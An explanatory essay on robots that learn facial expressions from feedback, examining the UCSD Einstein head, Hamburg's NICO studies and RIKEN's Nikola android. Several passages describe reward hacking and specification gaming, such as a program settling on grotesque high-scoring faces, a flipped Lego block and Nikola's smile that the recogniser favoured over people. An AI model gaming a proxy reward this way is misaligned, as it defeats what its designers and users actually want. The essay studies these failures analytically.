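# Unintended expressions in robots taught by feedback: the UCSD smiling robot and the wider evidence

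## What counts as an unintended expression in a taught robot

Robots that deal with people often have faces, which have to move in ways people can read. Most engineers set each expression by hand, motor by motor. A few laboratories have instead had a program learn the motor commands from feedback about how the face looks. A robot taught this way may end up with an unintended expression, a display or movement that people read as expressive but that the designers did not aim for. Whether this happens, and whether the feedback causes it, affects how to design a reward for a machine that people will watch.

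The usual example is a robot head with Albert Einstein's face at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). A UCSD press release, *Robot Learns to Smile and Frown* (2009), credited the head's smile to "self-guided learning", and cs4fn, a computing magazine for schools, said that a program gave the robot a reward signal whenever its features looked like a real expression. *Learning to Make Facial Expressions* (2009), the paper behind the story, describes a different kind of learning, with no reward. Wu, Butko and colleagues recorded the results of random movements and fitted a regression, a formula matched to past measurements, to them.

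### Two ways to teach a face

Picture a rubber-skinned head with ten small motors behind the skin, whose makers want it to smile.

In supervised learning, somebody or something supplies the right answers. For example, a technician poses the robot's face by hand a few hundred times, photographs each pose and records the position of every motor. The program then fits a formula that predicts the motor positions from a photograph. If the formula puts the cheek motor at 31 degrees and the technician recorded 40, the difference gives the size and direction of the error, and the program adjusts the formula to shrink it. Afterwards, the formula can predict motor positions from a photograph of a new smile.

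In reinforcement learning, the program learns from scores rather than right answers. It tries some motor positions, a camera photographs the result, and either an expression recogniser (software that estimates facial movements or emotions from an image) or a person with a button gives it a single number. From a score of 0.3, the program cannot tell which of the ten motors was wrong or whether any other pose could score higher. Researchers call this evaluative feedback, meaning feedback that rates an action without identifying the right one. The Gureckis Lab, a psychology group at New York University, compares it to school grades in its teaching notes. A student cannot work out how to answer a question from the grade alone.

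With nothing but scores to go on, the program has to experiment. In the simplest version it keeps an average for every pose it has tried,

$$Q(a) = \frac{\text{sum of the scores that pose } a \text{ has received}}{\text{number of times the program has tried pose } a}$$

and mostly repeats the pose with the highest average, but now and then picks one at random. The random picks matter. If pose A has averaged 0.6 over twenty tries and pose B got 0.5 on its only try, a program that always repeats the leader will never discover that B would average 0.8 in the long run. They are also where many of the surprises come from, since no designer drew up the list of faces that random trying will turn up.

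The UCSD head's learning was supervised. Each random face it made came with its own right answer, the motor positions that had just produced it, and no score made any face more likely to recur. The two kinds of learning are easy to confuse in its case, probably because it too made random faces.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number the system receives after an action, and training makes it as large as possible. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its action in each situation. For example, a robot head on a reception desk might take one pose when a visitor walks up and another when she leaves. When the reward arrives late, as it would if the makers rewarded the program for visitors who stay to talk, designers also set a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With a discount factor of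 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81, and with a factor of 0 it counts for nothing.

### When the score and the purpose come apart

The makers of the head want visitors to see a friendly smile. The training program has no direct measure of that, so they reward the recogniser's score. The score is a proxy, a measurable thing that designers reward in place of what they want. Most machine learning uses proxies. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passed tests, which stand in for working code.

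Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head can make three faces.

| Face | Recogniser's score | Visitors who see a friendly smile |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle smile | 0.70 | 80% |
| Broad smile | 0.80 | 90% |
| Bared teeth, staring eyes | 0.95 | 10% |

If the program tries only the two smiles in a short training run, it will settle on the broad one, and nobody will complain about the reward. In a longer run with the same reward, it also tries the bared teeth and settles on those instead. The runs differ only in how thoroughly the program searched. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Specification gaming* that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate and unwanted solution that a poorer algorithm would have missed.

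*Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and attributes it to the specification rather than the algorithm. In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block upside down. Many researchers call the same thing reward hacking, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, defines formally.

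### Four meanings of "unintended"

People who call a robot's expression unintended can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different repair.

The most obvious kind of unintended expression is a *shortfall*, a display that misses its target. For example, a head trained to look surprised might look sleepy to visitors because its brow motors are too weak to lift the rubber. We can learn very little about feedback from such a failure, because a badly built robot with hand-set expressions would have the same problem. UC San Diego acknowledged shortfalls in its Einstein head, noting that some learned expressions were still awkward, possibly because the model was too simple.

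An *inherited trait* is a regular feature that nobody asked for and that came from the data or the instrument behind the feedback. For example, if the recogniser's developers trained it on photographs of actors who tended to tilt their heads when they smiled, tilted smiles would score a little higher than straight ones, and the robot would learn to tilt its head at every visitor. The smile would still work, and visitors might even like it better. If someone wanted to correct the tilt, the remedy would be different photographs. Wu and colleagues similarly thought the symmetry of their robot's learned movements was "likely" to come from a collection of mostly symmetric faces behind their recogniser.

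A *gamed display* scores well but defeats the purpose of the scoring, as the bared teeth in the table do. To fix it, the designers have to change what they reward, because more training or stronger motors will not help.

The last kind is the *incidental signal*, a movement that the system learned for another purpose and that people take as expression. For example, a hospital delivery robot trained with a penalty for bumping into staff might learn to stop short before every open door, and the nurses might decide that it is shy. No one trained it to display anything, and the engineers might not hear of the shyness until they visit the ward. Quanta Magazine gives what may be a real case, in which self-driving cars developed a habit of backing up a little at four-way stops. The magazine explains this as a signal to human drivers to go ahead. Its one sentence on the habit does not say what objective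 the cars were following or how drivers interpreted the movement, so the case illustrates the idea but does not establish it.

It is not always clear whether an expression is an inherited trait or a gamed display. Rogero describes a case of reward hacking that involved no reinforcement learning. Models trained on labelled chest scans to spot pneumonia did so partly by recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. The models took this trait from their data, but it also defeated their purpose, since they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. It is more useful to ask whether what the designers wanted survives, as it does with the tilted head but largely did not with the scans.

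### A test for the cases

Four questions decide how much a given case says about robots taught by feedback:

1. Did the system learn the behaviour from evaluative feedback?
2. Do people read the behaviour as expression?
3. Did it depart from an intent that the designers had documented?
4. Did the feedback cause the departure, rather than the hardware or a weak model?

Most robots with expressive faces don't qualify, because they did not learn their expressions. Rawal and Stock-Homburg (2021), in *Facial emotion expressions in human-robot interaction*, surveyed the literature from 2000 to 2020 and tabulated 16 studies of robots that produce facial expressions. Engineers had coded the expressions by hand in 13 of them. The other three used machine learning, and only one of those used reinforcement learning. The survey left out studies of a single emotion, such as a smile alone, so the true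 number of candidates is somewhat higher, but still small.

Testing whether people read a robot's behaviour as expression requires observers, preferably ones who did not build the robot and do not know which emotion it is supposed to show. The test measures how people interpret the behaviour, so it does not depend on whether the robot feels anything, and the robot's display is not evidence that it does.

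The definition includes the word "documented" because surprise is a poor guide to intent. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both were novel solutions that nobody had planned. They place the two on one spectrum and concede that no objective method separates welcome solutions from unwelcome ones. Without a statement of intent made before training, designers can later claim they intended only the results they like.

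Stated aims are always incomplete, though. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people who are asked what they want from an autonomous car will answer "collision avoidance", but turn out to have many other preferences. A very safe car brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Similarly, the makers of a smiling robot head will specify "smile" and forget to add "without staring". It seems fair to count a behaviour as a departure if it conflicts with the stated aim or regularly adds something the aim doesn't mention. It also seems fair to give less weight to a complaint that the designers thought of only after seeing the result.

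The hardest question is whether the feedback caused the behaviour, and researchers often cannot answer it from the data they have. The UCSD head learned the upper half of its face better than the lower half. Wu and colleagues suspected that the robot's moustache may have confused the recogniser, but they also acknowledged that their linear model might suit the lower face less well. The feedback caused the problem only if the moustache was responsible. Removing the moustache and repeating the training would have done much to settle the question. More generally, researchers can test whether feedback is the cause by keeping the hardware and learning program fixed, changing only the feedback, and seeing whether the odd behaviour goes away.

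A shortfall usually fails this last question. A gamed display passes almost by definition, provided someone has checked that the score did favour the behaviour. An incidental signal passes only in part, because the feedback explains why the robot stops at the door, but it looks shy because of the nurses' habits of reading people.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. A case report, such as the paper on the Einstein head, can show that a behaviour occurred and describe in detail how the robot was learning at the time, but it cannot show how common the behaviour is. It is also weak evidence about causes, because it usually covers one robot and one training run, with nothing to compare them to.

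Experiments are better at identifying causes, because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. But in most experiments on gamed rewards, the learner has no face. Experiments with a simulated arm or a game-playing program can show that rewarding a score draws behaviour away from its intended purpose, but not that people would see the result as an expression. User studies, by contrast, can show what people see in a robot's movement and how much they agree, even when an engineer scripted every movement and the robot learned nothing.

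An argument or thought experiment can show what would follow if a sufficiently capable machine pursued a certain reward, and it can expose assumptions designers didn't know they were making, but it is not evidence that any machine has behaved that way. Observations of deployed systems provide some of that evidence, because they cover large numbers of real users and behaviour that persisted outside a laboratory. But companies change many things between versions of a product and choose which records to publish, so outsiders can seldom isolate the effect of feedback. The best-documented deployed systems are also language models, which have no face to move, so they provide evidence about how training by approval affects behaviour, but only by analogy about how it would affect a smile.

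## Case report: the UCSD Einstein robot

Hanson Robotics built the Einstein head with 31 servos, small motors that a computer can move to a chosen position. Twenty-seven push or pull on the rubber skin of the face, and four move the neck. To set up an expression by hand, an expert must find a position for each servo by trial and error, and start again when a servo fails or begins to work differently. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Humanoid Robot Modeling and Control*, Wu (2013) put the time at weeks for each expression on a later robot with only 18 facial servos. Wu and colleagues wanted the Einstein head to learn its own settings instead.

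The UCSD researchers needed a description of the face that a program could measure, so they used the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed for behavioural scientists. FACS divides expressions into action units, basic visible movements that correspond roughly to single muscles. For example, action unit 1 raises the inner brow, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A trained coder lists the action units in a photograph and grades the intensity of each on a five-step scale.

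The UCSD laboratory had already written software to do the coder's job, the Computer Expression Recognition Toolbox (CERT). *The Computer Expression Recognition Toolbox (CERT)* (Littlewort, Whitehill and colleagues, 2011) describes a slightly later version than the one used in the robot study. The software finds the face in a video frame, scales it to a patch 96 pixels square and passes the patch through 72 filters, which respond to stripes of different widths and angles. A separate classifier for each action unit then compares the result with a boundary between faces that show the movement and faces that don't. The distance from the boundary is the estimate of intensity. Given two images, one with a certain movement and one without, the 2011 version picked the one with the movement about 90% of the time for posed expressions and about 80% of the time for spontaneous ones. These results are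 for human faces, and Wu and colleagues did not report CERT's accuracy on the robot's rubber face.

The head had no touch or stretch sensors in its skin, so the researchers treated CERT as a substitute for proprioception, the sense by which people feel what their own muscles are doing. Like a stretch sensor's output, CERT's output described the face without rating it.

### From random faces to a formula

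The robot began by making faces at random. Researchers call this motor babbling, by analogy with infants, who babble and wave their arms before they can talk or reach for things. For each face, the program picked a position for every servo from that servo's safe range, with all positions equally likely. It picked each servo's position independently, so the left brow might rise while the right one sank.

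The researchers excluded eight servos that move the eyes, jaw and neck, because CERT could not yet detect the related movements. They disabled two more after random movements made servos pull against each other and burn out. That left at most 21 servos in use.

The program collected 500 pairs, each consisting of the servo positions and the 12 action-unit readings that CERT produced from the resulting face. To these pairs the researchers fitted an inverse model, a mapping that runs backwards from a desired result to the motor commands that should produce it. For servo $i$, they looked for the weights $c_i$ and the constant $b_i$ that minimise

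$$\sum_{j=1}^{500} \left( F_j^{\top} c_i + b_i - s_{ij} \right)^2$$

Here $F_j$ is the list of 12 readings for face $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is the position of servo $i$ when the robot made that face. The part in brackets is the error in guessing the position from the readings. Each servo gets 12 weights and one constant, so a model of 21 servos has 273 numbers. A computer can find the best values in a single calculation. The researchers reported that training took less than an hour.

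To produce an action unit such as the inner brow raise, the researchers took CERT's readings of the relaxed face, added 1 to the inner brow reading and left the other 11 unchanged. They put these values into the formula and moved the servos to the resulting positions. Because the formula is linear, adding 1 to a reading shifts each servo by the weight that links it to that action unit, and when two action units are requested together, their shifts are added. This is how the robot could make expressions that, according to UC San Diego's press release, it had never encountered.

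Wu and colleagues measured success by the correlation between the formula's predicted servo positions and the true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no predictive power.

| Part of the face | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Lower | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Judging roughly by the squared test correlations, the readings could account for about half of the servos' variation in the upper face and a quarter in the lower. The correlation fell by nearly the same amount in both regions between training and test, so it seems unlikely that the lower face did worse because the formula had memorised its training examples.

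The researchers suggested that either the moustache or the linear model might explain the weaker results in the lower face. They could easily have tested this by fitting a nonlinear model to the same 500 pairs. If the lower face had then done as well as the upper face, the linear model would probably have been the cause. When Wu reprinted the paper in his thesis four years later, the text still described both explanations as under investigation.

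I would not expect either explanation to account for the whole gap, though.

 Twelve readings cannot fix the positions of 21 servos that move independently, however well CERT works.

The correlations also do not show whether a visitor would recognise a raised brow on the robot. The only evidence is the researchers' own opinion that the learned action units were "subjectively" more realistic than those Hanson Robotics had set by hand. They reported no comparison by outside observers.

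### Where the reward came from

UC San Diego's press release gave a fair account of the method, describing random movements, CERT and a mapping from expressions to motors. It also mentioned a mirror in which the robot could see itself, whereas the paper describes a video camera. Live Science's *Freaky Robot Is a Real Einstein* also described a map between expressions and motors. Other outlets gave a different impression. Popular Science (2009) said that infants contort their faces, watch how their parents react and adjust, and that the UCSD group was applying the same strategy to a robot. In cs4fn's *Making faces*, which credits Wired Science as its source, a reward signal replaces the adults who respond warmly to a baby's smile and makes the robot more likely to repeat the rewarded expressions.

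If that had been so, face 500 would have looked more human than face 1. In Wu and colleagues' published study, face 500 was just as random as face 1.

Wu and colleagues noted that people tend to mimic the expressions of whoever they are dealing with, and suggested that this could work as a mirror, showing a learner what its own face looks like. A parent provides as much of this information by copying a baby's frown as by copying its smile, whereas responding only to smiles teaches the baby which face to make.

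Both the magazines and the laboratory used the word "reward". In the introduction to his thesis, Wu wrote that CERT provided a "quantitative reward signal" and evaluated "the goodness of an expression" during random exploration. He was describing work on Diego-San, a robot child that UC San Diego's *Machine Perception Lab Shows Robotic One-Year-Old on Video* presented as the next step after the Einstein head. According to Wu, Diego-San learned six basic emotional expressions as well as single action units. For the method, he referred readers to his fifth chapter, which reprints the 2009 paper on Einstein, including the regression.

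Perhaps the laboratory later scored Diego-San's expressions with CERT without writing up the method, and the magazines had picked up an early description of the plan. Or Wu may have used "reward" loosely, to mean any number returned after a movement. The second explanation seems more likely, since the chapter he cited contains no reward and the thesis has no other chapter on faces.

The Einstein study was not reinforcement learning as Wu's thesis defines it. CERT returned 12 numbers rather than a single reward, higher numbers did not count as better, and the program had no policy to adjust. The study does resemble half of what Wu calls model-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns both how its body responds to commands and how to earn reward. The Einstein head learned only how its body responds. Wu's thesis includes a new reinforcement-learning algorithm, but he tried it on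 other tasks, such as kicking a ball.

Others have classified the 2009 study by Wu and colleagues in the same way. Its catalogue entry has "feedback" and "self-guided learning" among its keywords, but not "reinforcement learning". *Facing the FACS* (Auflem, Kohtala and colleagues, 2022) used random movements to train a different robot face. It describes what is apparently the UCSD study as a linear mapping between action units and servos.

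### Whether the robot smiled

UC San Diego's headline described the robot as smiling and frowning. cs4fn added surprise and anger, and Live Science added sadness. The pictures in Wu and colleagues' paper show five learned action units: raising the inner brow, raising the outer brow, lowering the brow, widening the eyes and wrinkling the nose. The paper mentions smiles only when discussing people. Wu and colleagues wrote that they were still investigating whole expressions such as happiness and anger, which are in principle combinations of action units.

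The robot could probably have pulled up the corners of its lips on request. The text of the paper names six of the 12 action units that CERT read, the five in the pictures and a chin raise. Littlewort and colleagues trained the 2011 version on all their databases for 11 action units, including these six and the lip corner puller, which they describe as present in all smiles. An earlier version with 12 detectors very likely had it too, although the set changed between versions. The 2011 paper lists 19 action units, and the project page by Littlewort, Wu and colleagues, *The Computer Expression Recognition Toolbox*, lists 30.

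Even so, the smile would have come from the half of the face that the model handled worse, and without the jaw, whose servo the researchers had excluded. The robot may well have smiled on camera, but Wu and colleagues published no measurement of how well it did so.

### What nobody had programmed

The head did several things that no one had designed. None of them came from evaluative feedback, so the answer to the first question of the test is no. The other questions are still worth asking, with CERT's readings in place of a reward. On intent, the primary goal according to the paper was to "approximate the appearance of human facial muscle movements with the available motors".

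| What happened | Did people see it as expression? | Did it conflict with the aim? | Did CERT's readings cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right moved together | Yes, as part of other expressions | No | Probably |
| An eyelid dropped when the brows lowered | Yes, the researchers did | No | Probably |
| Lip servos imitated a chin bulge | Yes, the researchers did | No | Probably |
| Nearby servos replaced a dead one | Not reported | No | Yes, after a new fit |
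| Opposed servos burned out | No | Yes | No, random movement did |
| Some expressions looked awkward | Yes, the researchers did | Yes | Unclear |

The symmetry is the most instructive of these. Nobody built symmetry into Einstein's movements, and during babbling the two sides of the face moved together only by chance, yet the learned movements were symmetrical. In contrast, *Learning to Control an Android Robot Head for Facial Animation* (2024) reports that the designers of the robot in *Facing the FACS* moved the nose, brow and cheek servos symmetrically, which left only three values to predict.

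An invented example with two motors shows how lopsided data can produce a symmetrical face. One motor pulls the left corner of the lips by an amount $L$ and the other pulls the right corner by $R$. The program draws both independently from the range 0 to 1, and a detector reads their mean, $m = (L+R)/2$. A reading of 0.8 might come from 0.8 on both sides, from 1.0 on the left and 0.6 on the right, or from the reverse. Faces that lean left are as common as faces that lean right, so they cancel out, and the best guess for each side is 0.8. The regression gives the same answer. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each motor's position, the slope for the left motor is

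$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)} = \frac{\sigma^2/2}{\sigma^2/2} = 1$$

and the constant is 0. The right motor gets the same formula. A request for 0.8 therefore produces 0.8 on both sides. The robot never produces the pair 1.0 and 0.6, even though it has the same reading and babbling turns up pairs like it all the time.

The example also shows that a correlation of about 0.7 is not by itself evidence of a bad recogniser or a bad model. Here the detector makes no mistakes and the relation is perfectly linear, but the correlation between the left motor's true position and the best guess is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, because the mean contains no information about which side pulled harder. Its closeness to the 0.72 for Einstein's upper face is probably a coincidence.

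Wu and colleagues' explanation, that CERT was trained on mostly symmetrical faces, is plausible, but the smile in the example is symmetrical because the detector gives both sides equal weight. If the detector's output were $0.7L + 0.3R$ instead, a request for 0.8 would produce about 0.86 on the left and 0.66 on the right, and the robot would have a crooked smile. Symmetrical training images make equal weights likely but don't guarantee them, because a detector that used only the left half of the face would do just as well on those images. To test their explanation, the researchers could have retrained CERT on crooked faces and fitted the model again.

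The eyelid movement probably came from CERT too. An engineer lowering Einstein's brows by hand would move the two inner-brow servos. The model moved these servos and also closed an upper eyelid slightly, which made the robot look more human. According to the FACS manual, lowering the brows may also narrow the eyes in people, so CERT had presumably learned to associate the two.

The chin bulge comes closer to a trick. People raise the chin with a muscle that Einstein has no servo for, and the model produced the appearance of a bulge with three lip servos. This copies the look of a chin raise without the underlying movement, which was enough for the researchers because they were aiming for the look. The same bulge would defeat the purpose of an anatomical model of the face built for training surgeons.

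Wu and colleagues wrote that servo 6 had a major role in raising the outer brow, but also that the chin-raise reading best explained that servo's movement. They did not explain the discrepancy, which may be a slip in the text. If it isn't, CERT's chin reading was responding to something in the brow, and a request for a raised chin would have moved the brow too. That would be the study's best candidate for an unintended expression caused by the recogniser.

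After a servo burned out, the researchers ran the experiment without it, and the new model used a combination of nearby servos in its place. This was less impressive than the press release makes it sound. The two-motor example shows how regression can compensate without any special mechanism. If the right motor is dead and stays at 0, the reading is always half of $L$, so the regression sets $L$ to twice the requested reading. A request for 0.4, which used to produce 0.4 on each side, now produces 0.8 on the left and nothing on the right. The detector gives the same reading, but a visitor would see a smirk. Wu and colleagues did not report how Einstein's compensated expressions looked.

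The servos burned out because motor babbling moves them at random, which sometimes makes them pull against each other. Auflem and colleagues warn that many redundant actuators can also spoil the training data by working in opposite directions. The awkward expressions fell short of their targets, and the weak results for the lower face are consistent with the suspicion that the model was too simple.

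### Fitting a mapping and maximising a score

Suppose the detector in the two-motor example has a flaw. When both motors pull above 0.98, the rubber folds in a way that the detector wrongly scores as an enormous smile, and the reading jumps to 5. Such a jump is conceivable because CERT's readings were distances from a boundary, with no fixed maximum.

A program that received the reading as a reward, as the programs behind some other robots have, would settle on those folds as soon as it found them, and the robot's smile would become grotesque. The regression is much less likely to include them. Only one random face in 2,500 has both motors above 0.98, so fewer than one in five runs of 500 faces would contain one. Such a face would be recorded as a very high reading from an ordinary full pull. That mistake would lower the slope from 1 to about 0.56 and make the smile weaker, so that a request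 for 0.8 would produce only about 0.66 on each side.

The Einstein system had little opportunity to game its recogniser because the program never sought out more faces like those that had produced high readings, and its fit averaged over all the faces it had seen. When the researchers wanted an expression, they asked for a modest, fixed increase over the neutral face's reading rather than the highest reading possible.

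Fitting does not protect against frequent errors. If CERT had mistaken the moustache's shadow for a raised lip in half of the random faces, the formula would have included the shadow in every lip raise, even if nobody rewarded it.

Wu and colleagues planned changes that would have introduced some maximising into the system. They considered adding a fatigue term to keep the servos out of harmful positions, and they were experimenting with a program that chose its own movements to reduce the model's uncertainty as fast as possible. Such a program might choose faces that CERT misread, because their readings would be hard to predict, but it would move on to other faces once the model could predict those readings.

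## Experiments with robots that learned expressions from reward

Researchers at the University of Hamburg built a robot that responds to people with an expression and learns from a reward, which is close to what the magazines had imagined in 2009. They published three versions between 2016 and 2018. Only the last version drew its own faces, so only it could have produced an expression that nobody had designed.

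### Rewards for picking a ready-made face

The first version used the iCub head, which has LEDs for eyebrows and a mouth. In their 2016 paper *iCub*, Churamani, Cruz and colleagues gave their program seven ready-made faces, one for each of six basic emotions and a neutral one. A person showed the robot an expression, and the program had to respond with the matching face. A small neural network predicted the reward for each face, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the robot showed the face with the highest predicted reward.

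The person generated the reward by copying whatever face the robot had just shown. The program compared a picture of this copy with the picture of the person's original expression, and gave a higher reward the more alike they were. If a man smiled and the robot scowled, he would scowl to copy it, so the two pictures would differ and the reward would be low. Wu and colleagues had suggested that a robot could use human mimicry as a mirror, and the Hamburg group used that mimicry to calculate the reward.

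The robot can easily get a high score by accident. A user with a stiff face will produce two similar pictures whatever the robot does, so the robot could score nearly full marks for scowling in reply to his smile. The paper gives only preliminary results, does not report the number of participants, and states that the robot needed more than 100 interactions with each user to learn anything meaningful.

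For the second version, the group moved to NICO, a child-sized robot with two small LED grids for eyebrows and a larger one for the mouth. In *Teaching Emotion Expressions to a Human Companion Robot using Deep Neural Architectures*, Churamani, Kerzel and colleagues (2017) first tested seven designed faces on 20 people. About 95% recognised anger, happiness and sadness, and about 75% recognised surprise and the neutral face. People often mistook fear for surprise and did badly on disgust, so the researchers dropped fear and disgust and kept the other five faces.

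Ten new participants, in two groups of five, then taught NICO when to use them. Each participant completed ten rounds of five emotions, or 50 interactions. The participant showed an emotion, NICO replied with one of its five faces, and the participant rewarded a correct reply with a happy face or punished a wrong one with an angry face. The program updated itself 10 times after a reward and 100 times after a punishment, because the researchers did not want it to settle too early on the first face that was rewarded when it had so few to choose from.

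According to the paper, the program's training target came from a classifier that had labelled the participant's emotion. The happy or angry face the participant made in response only determined how many times the program repeated the lesson. This is closer to supervised learning than the word "reward" suggests. It also meant that angry feedback could reinforce a mistake. If the classifier mistook a participant's surprise for happiness, NICO would smile, the participant would scowl, and the program, if it worked as described, would train itself 100 times to smile at that look of surprise. This was probably rare, because the classifier labelled emotions nearly as well as human annotators did.

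In the first group, each participant started with an untrained program, and most taught it one or two expressions. The second group shared a program, so each participant continued where the previous one had stopped. This program had learned two expressions after the first participant and four after the fifth. It learned all five only after 100 more rounds, which were simulated using correct labels instead of participants' reactions.

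NICO chose from preset faces, so it could pick the wrong one but could not make a strange one. The researchers considered letting the faces emerge from trial and error but decided that there were too many possibilities. The robot's three grids have 256 LEDs in total, so even if each LED is only on or off, there are about $10^{77}$ possible faces.

### A robot that drew its own faces

In *Learning Empathy-Driven Emotion Expressions using Affective Modulations*, Churamani, Barros and colleagues (2018) searched a much smaller space of possible faces. They drew each eyebrow and each lip as a curve with a bump in the middle and a dip on either side. Four numbers between −1 and 1 set each curve's height, width, and vertical and sideways position. The two eyebrows and two lips therefore take 16 numbers, and any 16 values in that range produce a face.

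The program chose a face to suit what the researchers called the robot's mood, a running summary of how the person had been talking and looking. The mood consisted of five fractions that added up to 1. A conversation that was mostly sad with some anger might give 0.6 for sadness, 0.3 for anger, 0.1 for neutral, and 0 for happiness and surprise.

Two neural networks learned together. The actor takes the mood and outputs the 16 numbers. The critic takes the mood and the 16 numbers and predicts the reward. After each face, the critic adjusts itself to shrink the error

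$$\left( r - Q(s,a) \right)^2$$

where $s$ is the mood, $a$ is the face, $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's prediction and $r$ is the reward that the face earned. The actor then shifts its output in whichever direction raises $Q$.

The critic indicates which of the 16 numbers to change, which the score alone does not. For example, a critic already trained on hundreds of faces might estimate that centring the left eyebrow would raise the reward by 0.03 and that widening the mouth would lower it by 0.01. These estimates can be wrong, and they are least accurate for faces unlike any the robot has tried. If the critic wrongly predicts a high reward for such a face, the actor will move towards it, and the error will go undetected until the robot has shown that face to somebody.

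In most reinforcement learning, the critic's target also includes future rewards, in the form $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next mood and the next face. Churamani and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero because they treated each face as a complete episode. This was convenient, but it also prevented NICO from learning to make a face for the sake of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, if people were kinder to a robot after it looked miserable, the robot could learn to look miserable to earn those later rewards.

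In the first stage of training, a formula rewarded centred, symmetrical curves and applied further rules for each emotion, based on earlier studies of how people read NICO's faces. The program was trained on 1,500 moods, 500 of them random. In the second stage, six participants gave the rewards instead. Each told NICO a story in 21 short pieces and, after each piece, gave the maximum reward if they found its expression appropriate and nothing if they didn't. They then told it a second story in ten pieces and judged its replies, and ten annotators judged the same replies from recordings.

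This version meets the first criterion of the test, since NICO learned its faces from evaluative feedback. Whether it meets the second is less clear. Participants judged whether a face was appropriate, not which emotion it showed, and the 2017 recognition figures are for the five designed faces. The paper describes the new faces as good enough to tell the emotions apart, but reports no test of this with observers.

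The faces looked "slightly distorted" on the robot, which Churamani and colleagues attributed to the low resolution of the LEDs. They are very likely right, because the same curves looked better in simulation. Feedback did not cause the distortion, but the formula could not have penalised it either, because it scored the 16 numbers rather than the lit-up face. A reward based on a camera image might have led the program to curves that looked less distorted on an eight-by-eight grid.

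The mixed faces are a better candidate. When the mood combined anger and sadness, NICO produced a face that nobody had defined. The researchers wanted this and called it a significant improvement on their earlier robot, which had fixed faces. They wrote this after seeing the results, but there would have been little point in feeding the actor five fractions instead of one label if they had not wanted blends. The faces were therefore new but not unintended, so NICO fails the third question.

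The reward may also have contributed little to the blends. A network that has learned one face for anger and another for sadness will usually produce an intermediate face for an intermediate mood, whether or not it was trained with reward. That face may not look like a mixture of the two. If the eyebrow curve had a height of −0.5 for anger and 0.5 for sadness, the midpoint would be a flat eyebrow, and the robot would look blank. The study did not test whether observers saw both emotions, one or neither in NICO's blends.

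Participants and annotators often disagreed about which replies were appropriate. The paper gives the agreement between participants and the average annotator as a kappa of 0.51. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both judges had approved of 70% of the faces (an invented figure), they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.51 would mean that they agreed on about 79%. They would then have disagreed on about 12 of the 60 faces that NICO made for its six participants.

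The annotators judged NICO's replies more generously than the participants did. In one case, the participant thought a reply inappropriate but all ten annotators approved of it. Churamani and colleagues suggest that participants knew which emotion they meant to convey, whereas annotators saw only what they actually expressed. If so, the two groups can judge the same expression from NICO differently because they apply different standards. A robot trained by the person in front of it learns that person's standard, so bystanders may find its expressions odd.

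The 2009 Einstein head's movements came out symmetrical although no one had asked for symmetry. NICO's designers, by contrast, rewarded symmetry in the first-stage formula, so the program learned to avoid one raised eyebrow or a crooked smile. The participants could have rewarded such faces later, but only if NICO happened to make one, and each participant gave only 21 rewards, which is not many to undo the earlier training.

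### An android smile that pleased the software

The clearest case of a score differing from viewers' judgements involves Nikola, a child-faced android built at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Air pressure drives 35 actuators in its head. In *Optimizing Facial Expressions of an Android Robot Effectively*, Yang, Sato and colleagues (2023) had a program search for actuator settings that an expression recogniser would score highly. They used 24 of the actuators and moved matching ones on the left and right together, which left the program 14 numbers to choose.

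Their method, Bayesian optimisation, suits searches in which every trial is slow. After each trial, the program updates its estimated score for every setting, including untried ones, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries a setting whose estimate is both promising and highly uncertain. Each trial took about 20 seconds, and the program ran 100 for each of seven expressions, including neutral. It has no policy in the usual sense, because it looks for only one good face per emotion, but it does try faces and select for high scores, which is enough for the test's first question.

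The recogniser's scores rose for every expression except neutral. The researchers then showed photographs of the optimised faces to 40 people who knew nothing about the project, alongside photographs of faces that an expert had set by hand on the same robot. People rated the optimised faces as more convincing for anger, disgust, sadness and surprise. Their ratings did not differ significantly for fear or neutral. For happiness they preferred the expert's version, although the software had scored the optimised faces higher. Among the photographs of happy faces, those that the recogniser scored higher tended to get lower ratings from people.

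This is a mild case of a gamed display. The designers' stated aim was to produce expressions that convince human observers, but the reward led away from it. The hardware did not cause the problem, since the expert produced a better smile with the same actuators. Yang and colleagues suspected the recogniser, which was trained on human faces rather than androids. They also mentioned a cultural difference between their Japanese participants and the people whose judgements were used to train the software.

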